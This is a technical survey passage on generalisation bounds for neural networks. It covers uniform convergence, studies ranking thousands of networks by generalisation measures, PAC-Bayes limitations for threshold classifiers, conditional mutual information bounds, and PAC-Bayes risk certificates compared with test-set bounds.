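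In the linear example, a bound from the margin lemma is at least 1 − 3.5ε, where ε is the population risk, so it is almost vacuous when ε is small. For the conversion that adds the change in risk, the proof gives a lower limit of only about 0.22 on the bound when ε is small. A bound near 0.22 would be far above the true error but could still be informative.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not affect a bound on the noisy network itself, such as Dziugaite and Roy's 16%. Noise can be large enough to blur what the weights have memorised about individual examples, so the noisy network can also do well on S′. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny fluctuations that depend on the training data. On this view, bounds for noisy or compressed networks work because noise and compression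 suppress these fluctuations.

The argument also applies only to two-sided bounds, because it relies on the empirical risk on S′ being higher than the population risk, whereas users worry about it being lower. A truly one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no technique that gives one. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The argument does not cover guarantees that use examples kept out of training, including the disagreement method.

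The main published reply is *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019). They accept that uniform convergence can fail for any class that contains the learned classifier, and prove two such failures. But they apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a similar classifier that depends less on the training data. The gap between the learned classifier's population and empirical risk is the sum of three terms: the difference between the two classifiers' population risks, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference between their empirical risks. Uniform convergence has to bound only the surrogate's gap.

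In one example, each input is 2d random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The learned classifier is correct on every input except those obtained by reversing every bit of a training input. Its risk is tiny, but a uniform convergence bound is close to 1, because a sample made of these reversed inputs is as likely as the original. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and averages over all their possible values. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, the resulting bound on the learned classifier's expected generalisation gap is about 0.014 if the surrogate discards 20 bits, and about 0.00001 if it discards 30.

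The other example is linear regression with more features than data points, where the surrogate is the same regression fitted to noise-free labels. A correction to the paper adds a condition on the inputs that the original statement omitted. In both examples, constructing the surrogate requires the noise-free labels or the exact distribution of the inputs, which a practitioner does not have. The method can therefore explain why a classifier generalises, but it does not provide a certificate for a real network.

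### Ranking thousands of networks

Growth with n is one way the bounds fail to predict generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested predictive value more widely in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings, including width, depth, batch size and optimiser, with three values for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN (photographed house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The researchers trained every network to the same training loss, so that training error would not reveal which network generalised better.

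"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" computes more than 40 measures for each network, some taken from bounds and others from experimental work. It compares the ranking by each measure with the ranking by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for random guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking.

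The PAC-Bayes measures are based on how much random noise a network tolerates in its weights. For each network, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest noise level σ that kept training error at about 10%. The measure called "PAC-Bayes, weights and noise" below is essentially |w|²/4σ², the KL term for a prior centred at zero. Another measure uses only the noise level, with the noise scaled to the size of each weight. A network that tolerates a lot of noise lies in a flat region of the loss, so these are called flatness or sharpness measures. The worst-case version uses the most damaging change to the weights instead of a random one.

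| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, only width changes | τ, only depth changes | τ, average over the seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes, weights and noise | 0.29 | −0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled noise only | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
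| Worst-case sharpness, scaled | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered about 23% of all pairs of networks correctly, so reversing its ranking would have given a fairly good predictor. Scaled worst-case sharpness ordered about 74% correctly. The path norm did about as well as the PAC-Bayes flatness measures, although Dziugaite and Roy had found a path-norm bound vacuous on MNIST.

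A bound built from worst-case sharpness is always larger than the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound, because the most damaging change to the weights raises the loss more than a random one. In the study, however, the larger bound better predicted how the networks ranked by generalisation, with a τ of 0.40 against 0.29 for the PAC-Bayes bound.

Jiang and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) varied it in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, along with width, depth, learning rate and data set. They tested 24 measures in more than 1.6 million comparisons. For each test, they changed one setting, for example from three layers to six, trained ten networks with each value, and checked how often the measure predicted which group had the larger generalisation gap. They judged each measure by its worst result because averages can hide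 failures.

Every measure was wrong every time in at least one test. Most were reliable when only the amount of data changed, but some products of Frobenius norms grew with the amount of data in shallow, narrow networks, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. The effect of changing depth was hard to predict with any measure, though a few PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large fraction of the tests. Norm-based measures were best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. On average, the path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness again did well, and spectral norms did badly.

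Of 4,000 tests that changed only the width, 328 showed a difference in error larger than the measurement noise, so the rest had no detectable difference to predict. Among those 328, every measure did badly in its worst cases.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Without training any networks, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be tight for every training algorithm and every data distribution if the class of functions is rich compared with the sample.

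Seldin's example of students and birthdays shows why a bound that depends only on the returned function f, the sample and the class cannot always be tight. The class includes every possible assignment, and the learner returns an f that fits the sample. If f is the true assignment, its population risk is 0. If the learner memorised the sample and guessed the rest, the risk is at least 1/4 on average. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that whenever the VC dimension is at least 2n, any such estimate is off by about this much for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

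A bound that also takes the algorithm into account can do better, but not for all distributions. If the algorithm learns some tasks well and the class as a whole is too rich to learn, a sample from a difficult task can look just like one from an easy task. The algorithm then returns the same function for both tasks, but that function's error is very different on each. In one family of tasks with eleven labels, any estimate of the error is off by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

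Gastpar and colleagues argue that spectral, path-norm and PAC-Bayes flatness bounds fall under their theorem, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem does not imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. A PAC-Bayes bound can be tight on tasks that suit its prior and loose on others, as Dziugaite and Roy's results for true and random labels illustrate. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight.

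### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have weakened the case for the path norm. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST data set. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, 0.01, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm also kept growing after the network had fitted all its training data.

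The PAC-Bayes measure with weights and noise was much steadier, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is by far the hardest. A measure can therefore rank networks on one data set without reflecting how hard that data set is.

A PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights did better in this test. Its prior is the distribution of functions that a network computes with random weights, and its posterior is that prior restricted to functions that fit the whole training set. The KL divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of fitting the training set. If the divergence were 2,000 nats for 10,000 examples, the bound would be about 0.18. Harder data make p smaller and the bound larger. On two-class versions of the data, the bound ranked the three data sets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. Zhang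 and Louis estimate p with a Gaussian process, an approximation that holds for very wide networks. The bound does not depend on the choice of optimiser, and it applies to a random function from the posterior, not to the trained network.

Work on flatness continues, partly because simple measures of it are unreliable. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) points out that rescaling the weights can change a flatness measure without changing the network's function, and that one common measure, the largest curvature of the loss, sometimes falls as the generalisation gap grows. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) propose a measure that roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves strongly. They prove that it gives the expected gap for large samples if the network's confidence matches its accuracy and its errors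 are unrelated to how its outputs respond to the weights. They also report reliable estimates when the confidence condition fails, as long as the network is not too overconfident.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that PAC-Bayes and finite-class bounds can cover deterministic networks, and that recent bounds based on compression become tighter as models grow, whereas VC bounds become looser. Zhang and Louis question how much the tightness of a leading compression bound explains. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, its KL term hardly changed as the training set grew. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards that network's test error as the number of examples increased, even though the original networks fit their training data almost perfectly.

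## Thresholds on a line: a class where PAC-Bayes fails and VC theory succeeds

The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues applies to classes that are rich compared with the sample. Livni and Moran showed in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that PAC-Bayes bounds can also fail for one of the simplest classes, threshold classifiers on a line. VC bounds handle this class easily. A year later, other researchers fixed the failure using an idea from the proof of the VC bound.

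### An easy class to learn

On the grid of points 1, 2, ..., N, a threshold classifier with threshold k labels every point up to k as −1 and every later point as +1. A single point can receive either label, but no threshold labels a point +1 and a later point −1. The VC dimension is therefore 1, whatever the size of the grid.

A learner can return any threshold that fits the sample. That threshold errs only on the stretch between itself and the true one, which contains no examples from the sample. The chance that n examples all miss a given stretch of probability at least 1/4 is at most (3/4)ⁿ. The stretch can lie on either side of the true threshold, so the chance of an error above 1/4 is at most 2(3/4)ⁿ, which is below 1% for 19 examples. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the VC bound for zero training errors is 0.035 for every N.

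### Why the KL divergence grows with the grid

If the prior is uniform over the N thresholds, the divergence for any single threshold is ln N. A prior chosen using the data distribution can make the average divergence smaller. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the grid, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner sets its threshold at the largest negative example. This example lies about N/n grid points below the middle on average, and its position varies over a range of about that size. Even the best prior has to spread its probability over this range, so the average divergence is about ln(N/n) + 1. For a fixed n, this divergence increases without limit as N grows.

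Randomness helps in this case. Let Q be uniform over the thresholds between the last negative and the first positive example. A prior that covers a somewhat wider interval around the middle then gives a divergence of a few nats, however large N is.

This learner fails on a different distribution. Let the inputs be the powers of ten 10, 100, ..., 10ᴹ, all equally likely, with the true threshold halfway along the list. If the first positive example is 10ᵇ, at least 90% of the thresholds in Q lie between 10ᵇ⁻¹ and 10ᵇ, so Q again determines b almost exactly. Since b varies over a range of about M/n, the divergence grows like ln(M/n). The learner could instead spread Q evenly over the exponents, but it would then fail on inputs whose exponents are themselves powers of ten. Each time the learner adapts this way, the divergence depends on the grid size through one more nested logarithm.

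### The theorem and its proof

Livni and Moran prove that for every learner, every sample size n and every number K, there is a distribution that some threshold classifies perfectly, but on which the learner's posterior Q has either KL(Q||P) above K or population risk L(Q) above 1/4, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, whatever the prior P.

The distribution depends on the learner, and the prior may depend on the distribution. No single distribution could be hard for all learners, because a learner that knew the input distribution could choose from about 1/ε well-placed thresholds, one of which always has an error of at most ε. A uniform prior over these thresholds would give a divergence of about ln(1/ε).

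The theorem is also limited by its probability of 1/16. If a learner has error at most 1/4 on 99% of samples, its divergence must be large on at least 5% of them, but the bound could still be small on the rest.

The proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of orderly parts that large structures must contain, to show that the learner behaves regularly on some part of the grid, as the learner above does on the powers of ten. On this part, the prediction at a point x depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the sample and on how many sample points lie below x. The hard distribution is uniform on this part, with the true threshold in the middle.

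If the learner is accurate, the probability that a classifier drawn from Q predicts +1 must be near 0 at the far left and near 1 at the far right. On the regular part, this probability changes noticeably only at the n sample points, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at one of them.

If this sample point moves while the others stay fixed, the jump moves with it. Suppose the point has m equally likely positions. Someone who drew about n² classifiers from Q (ignoring a small logarithmic factor) could locate the jump by binary search. For most of the positions, the same number of draws from P would lead to that position with probability only about 1/m. The n² draws from Q must therefore have a total divergence of order ln m from those of P, or (ln m)/n² per draw.

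The size of the regular part, and with it m, tends to infinity with N, but extremely slowly. The guaranteed size contains the logarithm of N taken n times in succession, so the theorem only shows that the sample must grow at least like log\* N. This is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach a value of at most 1. With logarithms to base 2, log\* N is 5 for a grid of 2³² points and also for one of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ points. On a grid of 2⁶⁴ points, the guaranteed size for two examples is of order 10⁻¹¹, so the theorem does not restrict the divergence.

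Livni and Moran regard this as perhaps the biggest caveat, and leave open whether about log\* N examples are enough for a small PAC-Bayes bound. Their proof adapts an earlier impossibility result for differentially private learners, whose output distribution barely changes when one training example changes. Some private learners for thresholds need only about (log\* N)² examples.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) included the objection that the paper's PAC-Bayes bound is far from the tightest. The authors replied that the kl form can fail too. This follows from the theorem, because a perfect threshold exists for the hard distribution and the kl form also becomes vacuous when the divergence is large enough.

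### What this means for networks

A network with a single input can compute any threshold, and the theorem covers learners whose output is not a threshold, so it applies to network training. No training method can learn every threshold task and also have a small PAC-Bayes bound on each of them. Livni and Moran use the nearest-neighbour rule as a comparison. It gives a new point the label of the closest training example. On a line, this places the threshold halfway between the last negative and the first positive example, and the rule learns quickly. Any method that always has a good PAC-Bayes bound must do much worse than nearest neighbour on some distribution.

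The theorem does not predict what happens on a particular data set, because the hard distribution is chosen to be hard for one particular learner. Ordinary data may be much easier. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and none is within 0.01 of the true threshold. Then one of 50 evenly spaced thresholds classifies every input correctly, and a posterior concentrated on it has a divergence of 3.9 nats from a uniform prior over the 50. The theorem also doesn't affect Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16%, since they computed it for their own network and data.

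Computers also store numbers at finite precision. With 32-bit inputs there are at most 2³² thresholds, so under a uniform prior the KL term is at most about 22 nats. This bound is small because a threshold has only one parameter, but the corresponding bound for a network with many weights is large.

### A prior that sees 2n examples

The VC bound avoids the problem because it depends only on the number of ways the class can label 2n points, which are the training sample and an imaginary second sample (the ghost sample). Thresholds can label these points in 2n + 1 ways, wherever the points lie on the grid. An ordinary PAC-Bayes prior has to cover every place where the points might fall.

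Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, give the prior the same advantage. They arrange the 2n examples in n pairs, and a fair coin decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. The prior may depend on all the pairs but not on the coin flips. Audibert and Catoni had used such priors earlier. Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) also works through threshold classifiers, grouping all thresholds that give the same response on the training inputs.

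The ordinary proof requires that P not depend on the random sample. Here the 2n examples are fixed and only the coins are random. For a fixed function f, let dᵢ be the difference between its losses on the two members of pair i. The coin for pair i sets the sign of dᵢ in the ghost loss minus the training loss. Since |dᵢ| ≤ 1, the average of e^(λΣ±dᵢ) over the coins is at most e^(λ²n/2) for any λ > 0. P does not depend on the coins, so the averages over P and the coins can be swapped as before, and the bound stays valid.

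The change of measure then works as in the ordinary proof. Before applying Markov's inequality, one averages over the ghost sample. The ghost examples are new to the learner, so the average ghost loss of Q is its population risk. In the simplest version, with probability at least 1−δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/2 + (K + ln(1/δ))/(λn),

where K is the KL divergence averaged over ghost samples. If an upper limit on K is known in advance, the best λ gives a penalty of √(2(K + ln(1/δ))/n).

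**Why the divergence is small.** Grünwald and colleagues take P to be uniform over all the classifiers that the learner could return for some outcome of the coins. There are up to 2ⁿ outcomes, so the divergence could be as large as n ln 2, which would make the bound vacuous. A suitable learner can return far fewer classifiers. One such learner goes through the functions in the class in a fixed order and returns the first one with the fewest training errors. If it returns f, it would also return f if trained on all 2n inputs labelled by f. Two different outputs must therefore label the 2n points differently. A class of VC dimension d has at most about (2n)ᵈ labellings of these points, so the divergence is at most about d ln(2n).

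Using this does not require collecting a ghost sample, because the limit holds for every possible one. The result is a VC bound with a PAC-Bayes proof. It also covers a deterministic classifier, since P now puts positive probability on every classifier the learner might return.

The table gives the penalties for a single learned threshold with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, all in square-root form.

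| Bound | 32-bit inputs | 64-bit inputs | Unlimited precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, uniform prior over thresholds | 0.121 | 0.160 | infinite |
| PAC-Bayes, prior that sees 2n examples | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| VC bound from the first section | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

At 32 bits the ordinary prior gives the smallest penalty, because the ghost-sample proof has a larger constant. At 64 bits the ranking reverses.

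The construction does not give a useful bound for large networks, because their VC dimension d makes d ln(2n) too large. A smaller divergence would require knowing how much the trained network varies over the 2ⁿ possible training sets.

The same idea works when a few examples determine the classifier. If a rule builds a prior from k training examples, Grünwald and colleagues average this rule over all sets of k examples among the 2n. One of these is the set the rule actually used, so averaging adds at most k ln(2n) nats to the KL term. If the prior is instead trained on a known part of the data, the bound uses only the remaining examples.

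### Noisy labels: slow and fast rates

Grünwald and colleagues also address a weakness that does not depend on the prior. The kl form has a penalty of order K/n, where K is the divergence, only if the training error is close to zero. When the training error stays at q > 0, the penalty is about √(2q(1−q)K/n), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows. Wrong labels in the data and the noise added to a network's weights for PAC-Bayes bounds both keep q above zero.

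Suppose 10% of the labels in the threshold problem are wrong at random. With n = 10 million examples and a divergence of K = ln(2n) = 16.8 nats, the penalty is about 0.00055, while K/n is about 0.0000017. These figures leave out the confidence terms.

The slower rate is unnecessary for estimating the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned threshold f is than the best one, f\*. The losses of f and f\* differ only on points between the two thresholds. If these points have probability s and the labels are wrong with probability p, the squared difference of the losses averages s, and the excess risk is (1−2p)s. As f approaches f\*, the variance of the difference shrinks along with the excess risk, which therefore takes much less data to estimate.

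The general form of this property is the Bernstein condition, which states that for some constants B and β,

average of (loss of f − loss of f\*)² ≤ B · (excess risk of f)^β for all f in the class.

For the thresholds, β = 1 and B = 1/(1−2p), which is 1.25 at 10% noise (p = 0.1). If the learner minimises the training error, the complexity term in the bound of Grünwald and colleagues shrinks like (K/n)^(1/(2−β)), up to small logarithmic terms. The rate in n is 1/√n for β = 0, a condition that bounded losses always satisfy, and 1/n for β = 1. For thresholds with noisy labels, the rate is (ln n)/n.

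A high-probability bound still has a penalty of order 1/√n, because the training error of even a single fixed classifier differs from its population risk by about that much. This term does not depend on the divergence, and it disappears from the bound on the average gap between population and training risk. Bounds on the excess risk can also avoid it, because subtracting the loss of f\* cancels the fluctuation.

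The published bound improves on the slow penalty mainly by shrinking faster as the number of examples grows. In the case with 10 million examples, the published bound on the average gap is about 0.00006, roughly a ninth of the slow penalty. With 100,000 examples the two are almost equal, at about 0.0044 and 0.0047. The high-probability version has much larger constants, and at 100,000 examples its confidence term alone is about 2. Computing the bound also requires knowing β and B, which usually can't be determined from classification data.

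### The same limits for gradient descent

If P is the average of the learner's posteriors over all possible samples, the average divergence is the mutual information between the sample and the learner's output, which measures how much the output reveals about the training data. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) notes that this mutual information can be infinite even where generalisation is easy to prove. The conditional mutual information, a version based on 2n examples, is always finite. In *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) show that the conditional bound approaches the ordinary one as the number of held-out examples tends to infinity.

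Conditioning solves the problem for VC classes but not for gradient descent on convex losses. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Each input z has 2n² coordinates, all 0 except for a single 1 in a random position, and the loss of a weight vector w is −w·z. Gradient descent returns a vector with 1/√n in every position that occurs in the training set. In more than a third of cases, no two of the 2n examples share a position, and the training examples can then be identified exactly from the weights. The conditional bound is therefore at least about 1.4 for every n. The true gap between population and training loss is only about 1/√n, because each nonzero weight is so small.

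Adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not help in general. In a second example, whose dimension grows exponentially with n, any noise strong enough to hide the training set changes the loss by a constant amount, even if the noise level is tuned with full knowledge of the distribution. The result covers McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound and the conditional PAC-Bayes bound, with priors that average the posterior over samples. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether other priors would do better, and say that their result casts doubt on using Gaussian noise to study network training.

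More flexible comparisons can avoid the failures in these examples. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) projects the weights at random onto a few dimensions and rounds them. It then bounds the gap of this compressed model and adds the difference between that gap and the original model's. This gives bounds of order 1/√n on convex problems for which earlier conditional bounds did not shrink, including one from Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023). Like the surrogates of Negrea and colleagues, the method discards details of the weights that hardly affect the gap.

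Measuring only the losses does not remove the difficulty. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, studies an observer who sees only the difference between the two losses in each pair. For a family of convex problems that includes regularised logistic regression, every sufficiently accurate learner reveals on the order of n bits through these differences on some distribution. The standard bound therefore stays above a positive constant, although the true generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n. Much of the looseness comes from scaling the bound by the largest possible loss difference, when typical differences are far smaller. Scaling by their typical size gives a bound of the right order, but the typical size alone also gives such a bound, without any measure of information.

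## Priors learned from part of the data, and the comparison with a test set

The tightest numerical bounds for noisy networks use a prior trained on part of the data. The analyst splits the n training examples into two sets, trains a network on the first set, and centres the prior P on its weights. The posterior Q starts at P, and the learner may train it on all n examples. Only the second set enters the bound:

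kl(L̂₂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n₂/δ))/n₂.

Here n₂ is the number of examples held back from the prior, and L̂₂(Q) is the noisy network's error on them.

This is valid because fixing the first set also fixes P, and the held-back examples are still independent draws from the same source. The inequality therefore holds with probability at least 1−δ for every possible first set, and so also when the first set is random. Alquier describes this as applying the bound conditionally on the first part of the sample. Q may still depend on all of the data.

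Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed data-dependent priors in the mid-2000s. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid splitting the data between the prior and the bound. Their prior can depend on all of the data if a differentially private algorithm chooses it, but the bound then needs a correction for the remaining dependence. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the training algorithm Dziugaite and Roy used is private only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and they prefer to split the data.

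### When the split helps

Training the prior on half of the data leaves only half for the bound, so the trained prior must cut the KL divergence by more than half to reduce the penalty. This is often easy. In the example from the first section, with 60,000 training images, a distance of 10 from the starting weights and noise of 0.1, the divergence was 5,000 nats and the square-root penalty was 0.20. If a network trained on the first 30,000 images lies at a distance of 1 from the final weights, the divergence falls to 50 nats and the penalty to 0.03, even though only 30,000 images remain for the bound.

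A closer prior also allows less noise. At a distance of 10, noise of 0.01 gave a KL divergence of 500,000 nats and a vacuous bound, but at a distance of 1 it gives only 5,000 nats. The noisy network can then be almost as accurate as the trained one.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* that learning the prior from part of the data can help even an analyst who knows the data distribution exactly. They adapt Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose inputs have a short signal part and a long noise part. Training makes one pass through 100 examples, with a step size of 1/t for example t, and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. Because the steps shrink, the first 24 examples cause about 98% of the variation in the weights from one training sample to another.

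The best prior that uses no data is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples, and its expected divergence is about 50 nats. A prior that uses the first 24 examples lowers this to about 1 nat. In the linear PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and colleagues study, the first prior gives just above 1 and the second gives about 0.11. (These figures assume a noise variance of 1. The paper states 4, but with that value its formulas give an informative bound even without a split.) Part of this gap comes from the linear form. The kl form would give about 0.43 and 0.09, so the split would still reduce the bound by a factor of five.

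### Certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use the term "risk certificate" for a bound computed for a particular trained network. They trained the prior's centre on half the data by ordinary gradient descent, with dropout (randomly switching off units) to prevent overfitting. They gave every weight the same prior noise, with a standard deviation chosen between 0.005 and 0.1. They started Q at P and trained it on a bound with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss. They computed the certificate from the kl form, as Dziugaite and Roy had done.

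One of their training objectives replaces the square-root form with a formula that is tighter for small errors. If K is the right-hand side of the kl form, the formula is

L(Q) ≤ (√(L̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))².

With an empirical risk of 0.02 and K = 0.001, the square-root form gives 0.042, while this formula gives 0.027, almost exactly the kl value.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) removed the substitute loss. If the last layer has independent Gaussian weights, the output scores are Gaussian for any fixed draw of the earlier layers. The probability of misclassifying an input is then a smooth function of the scores' means and variances, so gradient descent can minimise the actual error rate.

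The table gives certificates for ten-class problems. The certificates from Dziugaite and colleagues hold with 95% probability, and the others hold with 96.5%. Each fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units.

| Task and network | Share of data used for the prior | Source | Test error, noisy network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.092 | 0.316 |
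| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, fully connected | none | Dziugaite and colleagues | 0.116 | 0.303 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 70% | Dziugaite and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | none | Clerico and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.135 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 50% | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 9-layer convolutional | 50% | Clerico and colleagues | 0.195 | 0.207 |
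| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | best share tried | Dziugaite and colleagues | about 0.20 | about 0.23 |

Training the prior reduces the certificate for the fully connected network by a factor of about ten. It also reduces the test error, because a data-free prior forces the network to keep its weights close to random ones or to tolerate a lot of noise. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound of 16% used a data-free prior, but for the easier two-class problem.

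Clerico and colleagues lowered the certificate for the convolutional MNIST network from 0.0155 to 0.0144. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, they reached 0.186 when they used half of the data to learn the prior and 0.160 when they used 70%. Their new objective helped most with data-free priors, where it lowered the best certificate for the MNIST network from 0.217 to 0.135.

In later work on data-free priors, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) derive another closed formula, L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K), which is never looser than the one above. They also show how to follow the gradient of the kl form directly, which Clerico and colleagues had already done, and how to correct the gradient when training uses a substitute loss.

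After tuning the weight of the KL term, all of their objectives gave a certificate of 0.315 for the fully connected MNIST network, almost the same as the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained for that architecture. On CIFAR-10 they reached 0.738 with a four-layer network of about 10,000 weights, where random guessing has an error of 0.9. They call this the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes result for networks on CIFAR-10, but given the certificates in the table, that can be true only for data-free Gaussian priors. For this kind of network, improving the prior tightens the certificate far more than improving the training objective.

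### What a plain test set would have given

García-Pérez and colleagues left out trained priors because they consider the method equivalent on CIFAR-10 to a train–test split with extra steps. An analyst could stop after training the prior and compute a test-set bound for it from the held-out examples.

Even when Q equals P and the KL divergence is zero, the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound contains ln(2√n₂/δ), whereas a test-set bound for one classifier contains only ln(1/δ). The extra ln(2√n₂) arises because the PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once. With 60 held-back examples, no errors and δ = 0.05, the test-set bound is 4.9% and the PAC-Bayes bound is 9.1%. This gap shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the PAC-Bayes bound can be tighter only if moving from P to Q lowers the error enough to offset it.

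Training the posterior achieved very little in the published experiments. For the 9-layer CIFAR-10 network of Clerico and colleagues, it reduced the error on the 25,000 held-back images from 0.193 to 0.191, with a divergence of about 1.8 nats. Allowing for the limited number of weight draws used to estimate that error raised the figure to 0.195, and the PAC-Bayes penalty raised it to 0.207. A test-set bound on the noisy prior, computed from the same images at the same confidence, would be about 0.200.

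*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 published certificates with test-set bounds, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13 cases. Eight of the certificates come from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and six from *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), which reported tight certificates on six data sets. Half of the 14 cases appear below.

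| Data set and network | Held-back examples | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 25,000 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

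Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 30,000 and 18,000 held-back images for CIFAR-10, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, which leaves only 25,000 and 15,000. The last two test-set bounds in the table use the corrected numbers, which raise them by less than 0.001. The comparison is also slightly hypothetical, because it uses the prior network's published test error in place of its error on the held-back examples. Neither point affects the ranking. The test-set bounds also cover the deterministic network at the centre of the prior, which is more useful than the noisy network covered by the certificates.

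Electricity is the only exception, with a difference of 0.006. On Spambase, with fewer than 2,000 held-back examples, the certificate is about 1.5 times the test-set bound.

### What the certificates offer in return

The main argument for PAC-Bayes certificates is that the learner can train on all of the data, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. For the tightest certificates, this advantage is small. On MNIST, the convolutional network at the centre of the prior, trained on 30,000 images, and the final noisy network both had a test error of 0.0104. Ordinary training on 57,600 images gave an error of 0.0092. For a network with that error, a test-set bound from 2,400 held-out images would be about 0.015, close to the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.0155. An analyst who wants an accurate network and a tight guarantee would do better to train on almost all of the data and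 keep a small test set. Dziugaite and colleagues give the same advice to anyone who wants only a tight bound.

A second argument is that the bound holds for every posterior at once, so the learner can vary the learning rate, stopping time or training objective for Q and keep the version with the best certificate, without any correction. Choosing among several priors does require a union bound, but with 210 priors, for example, this adds only 5.3 nats to the numerator of the bound.

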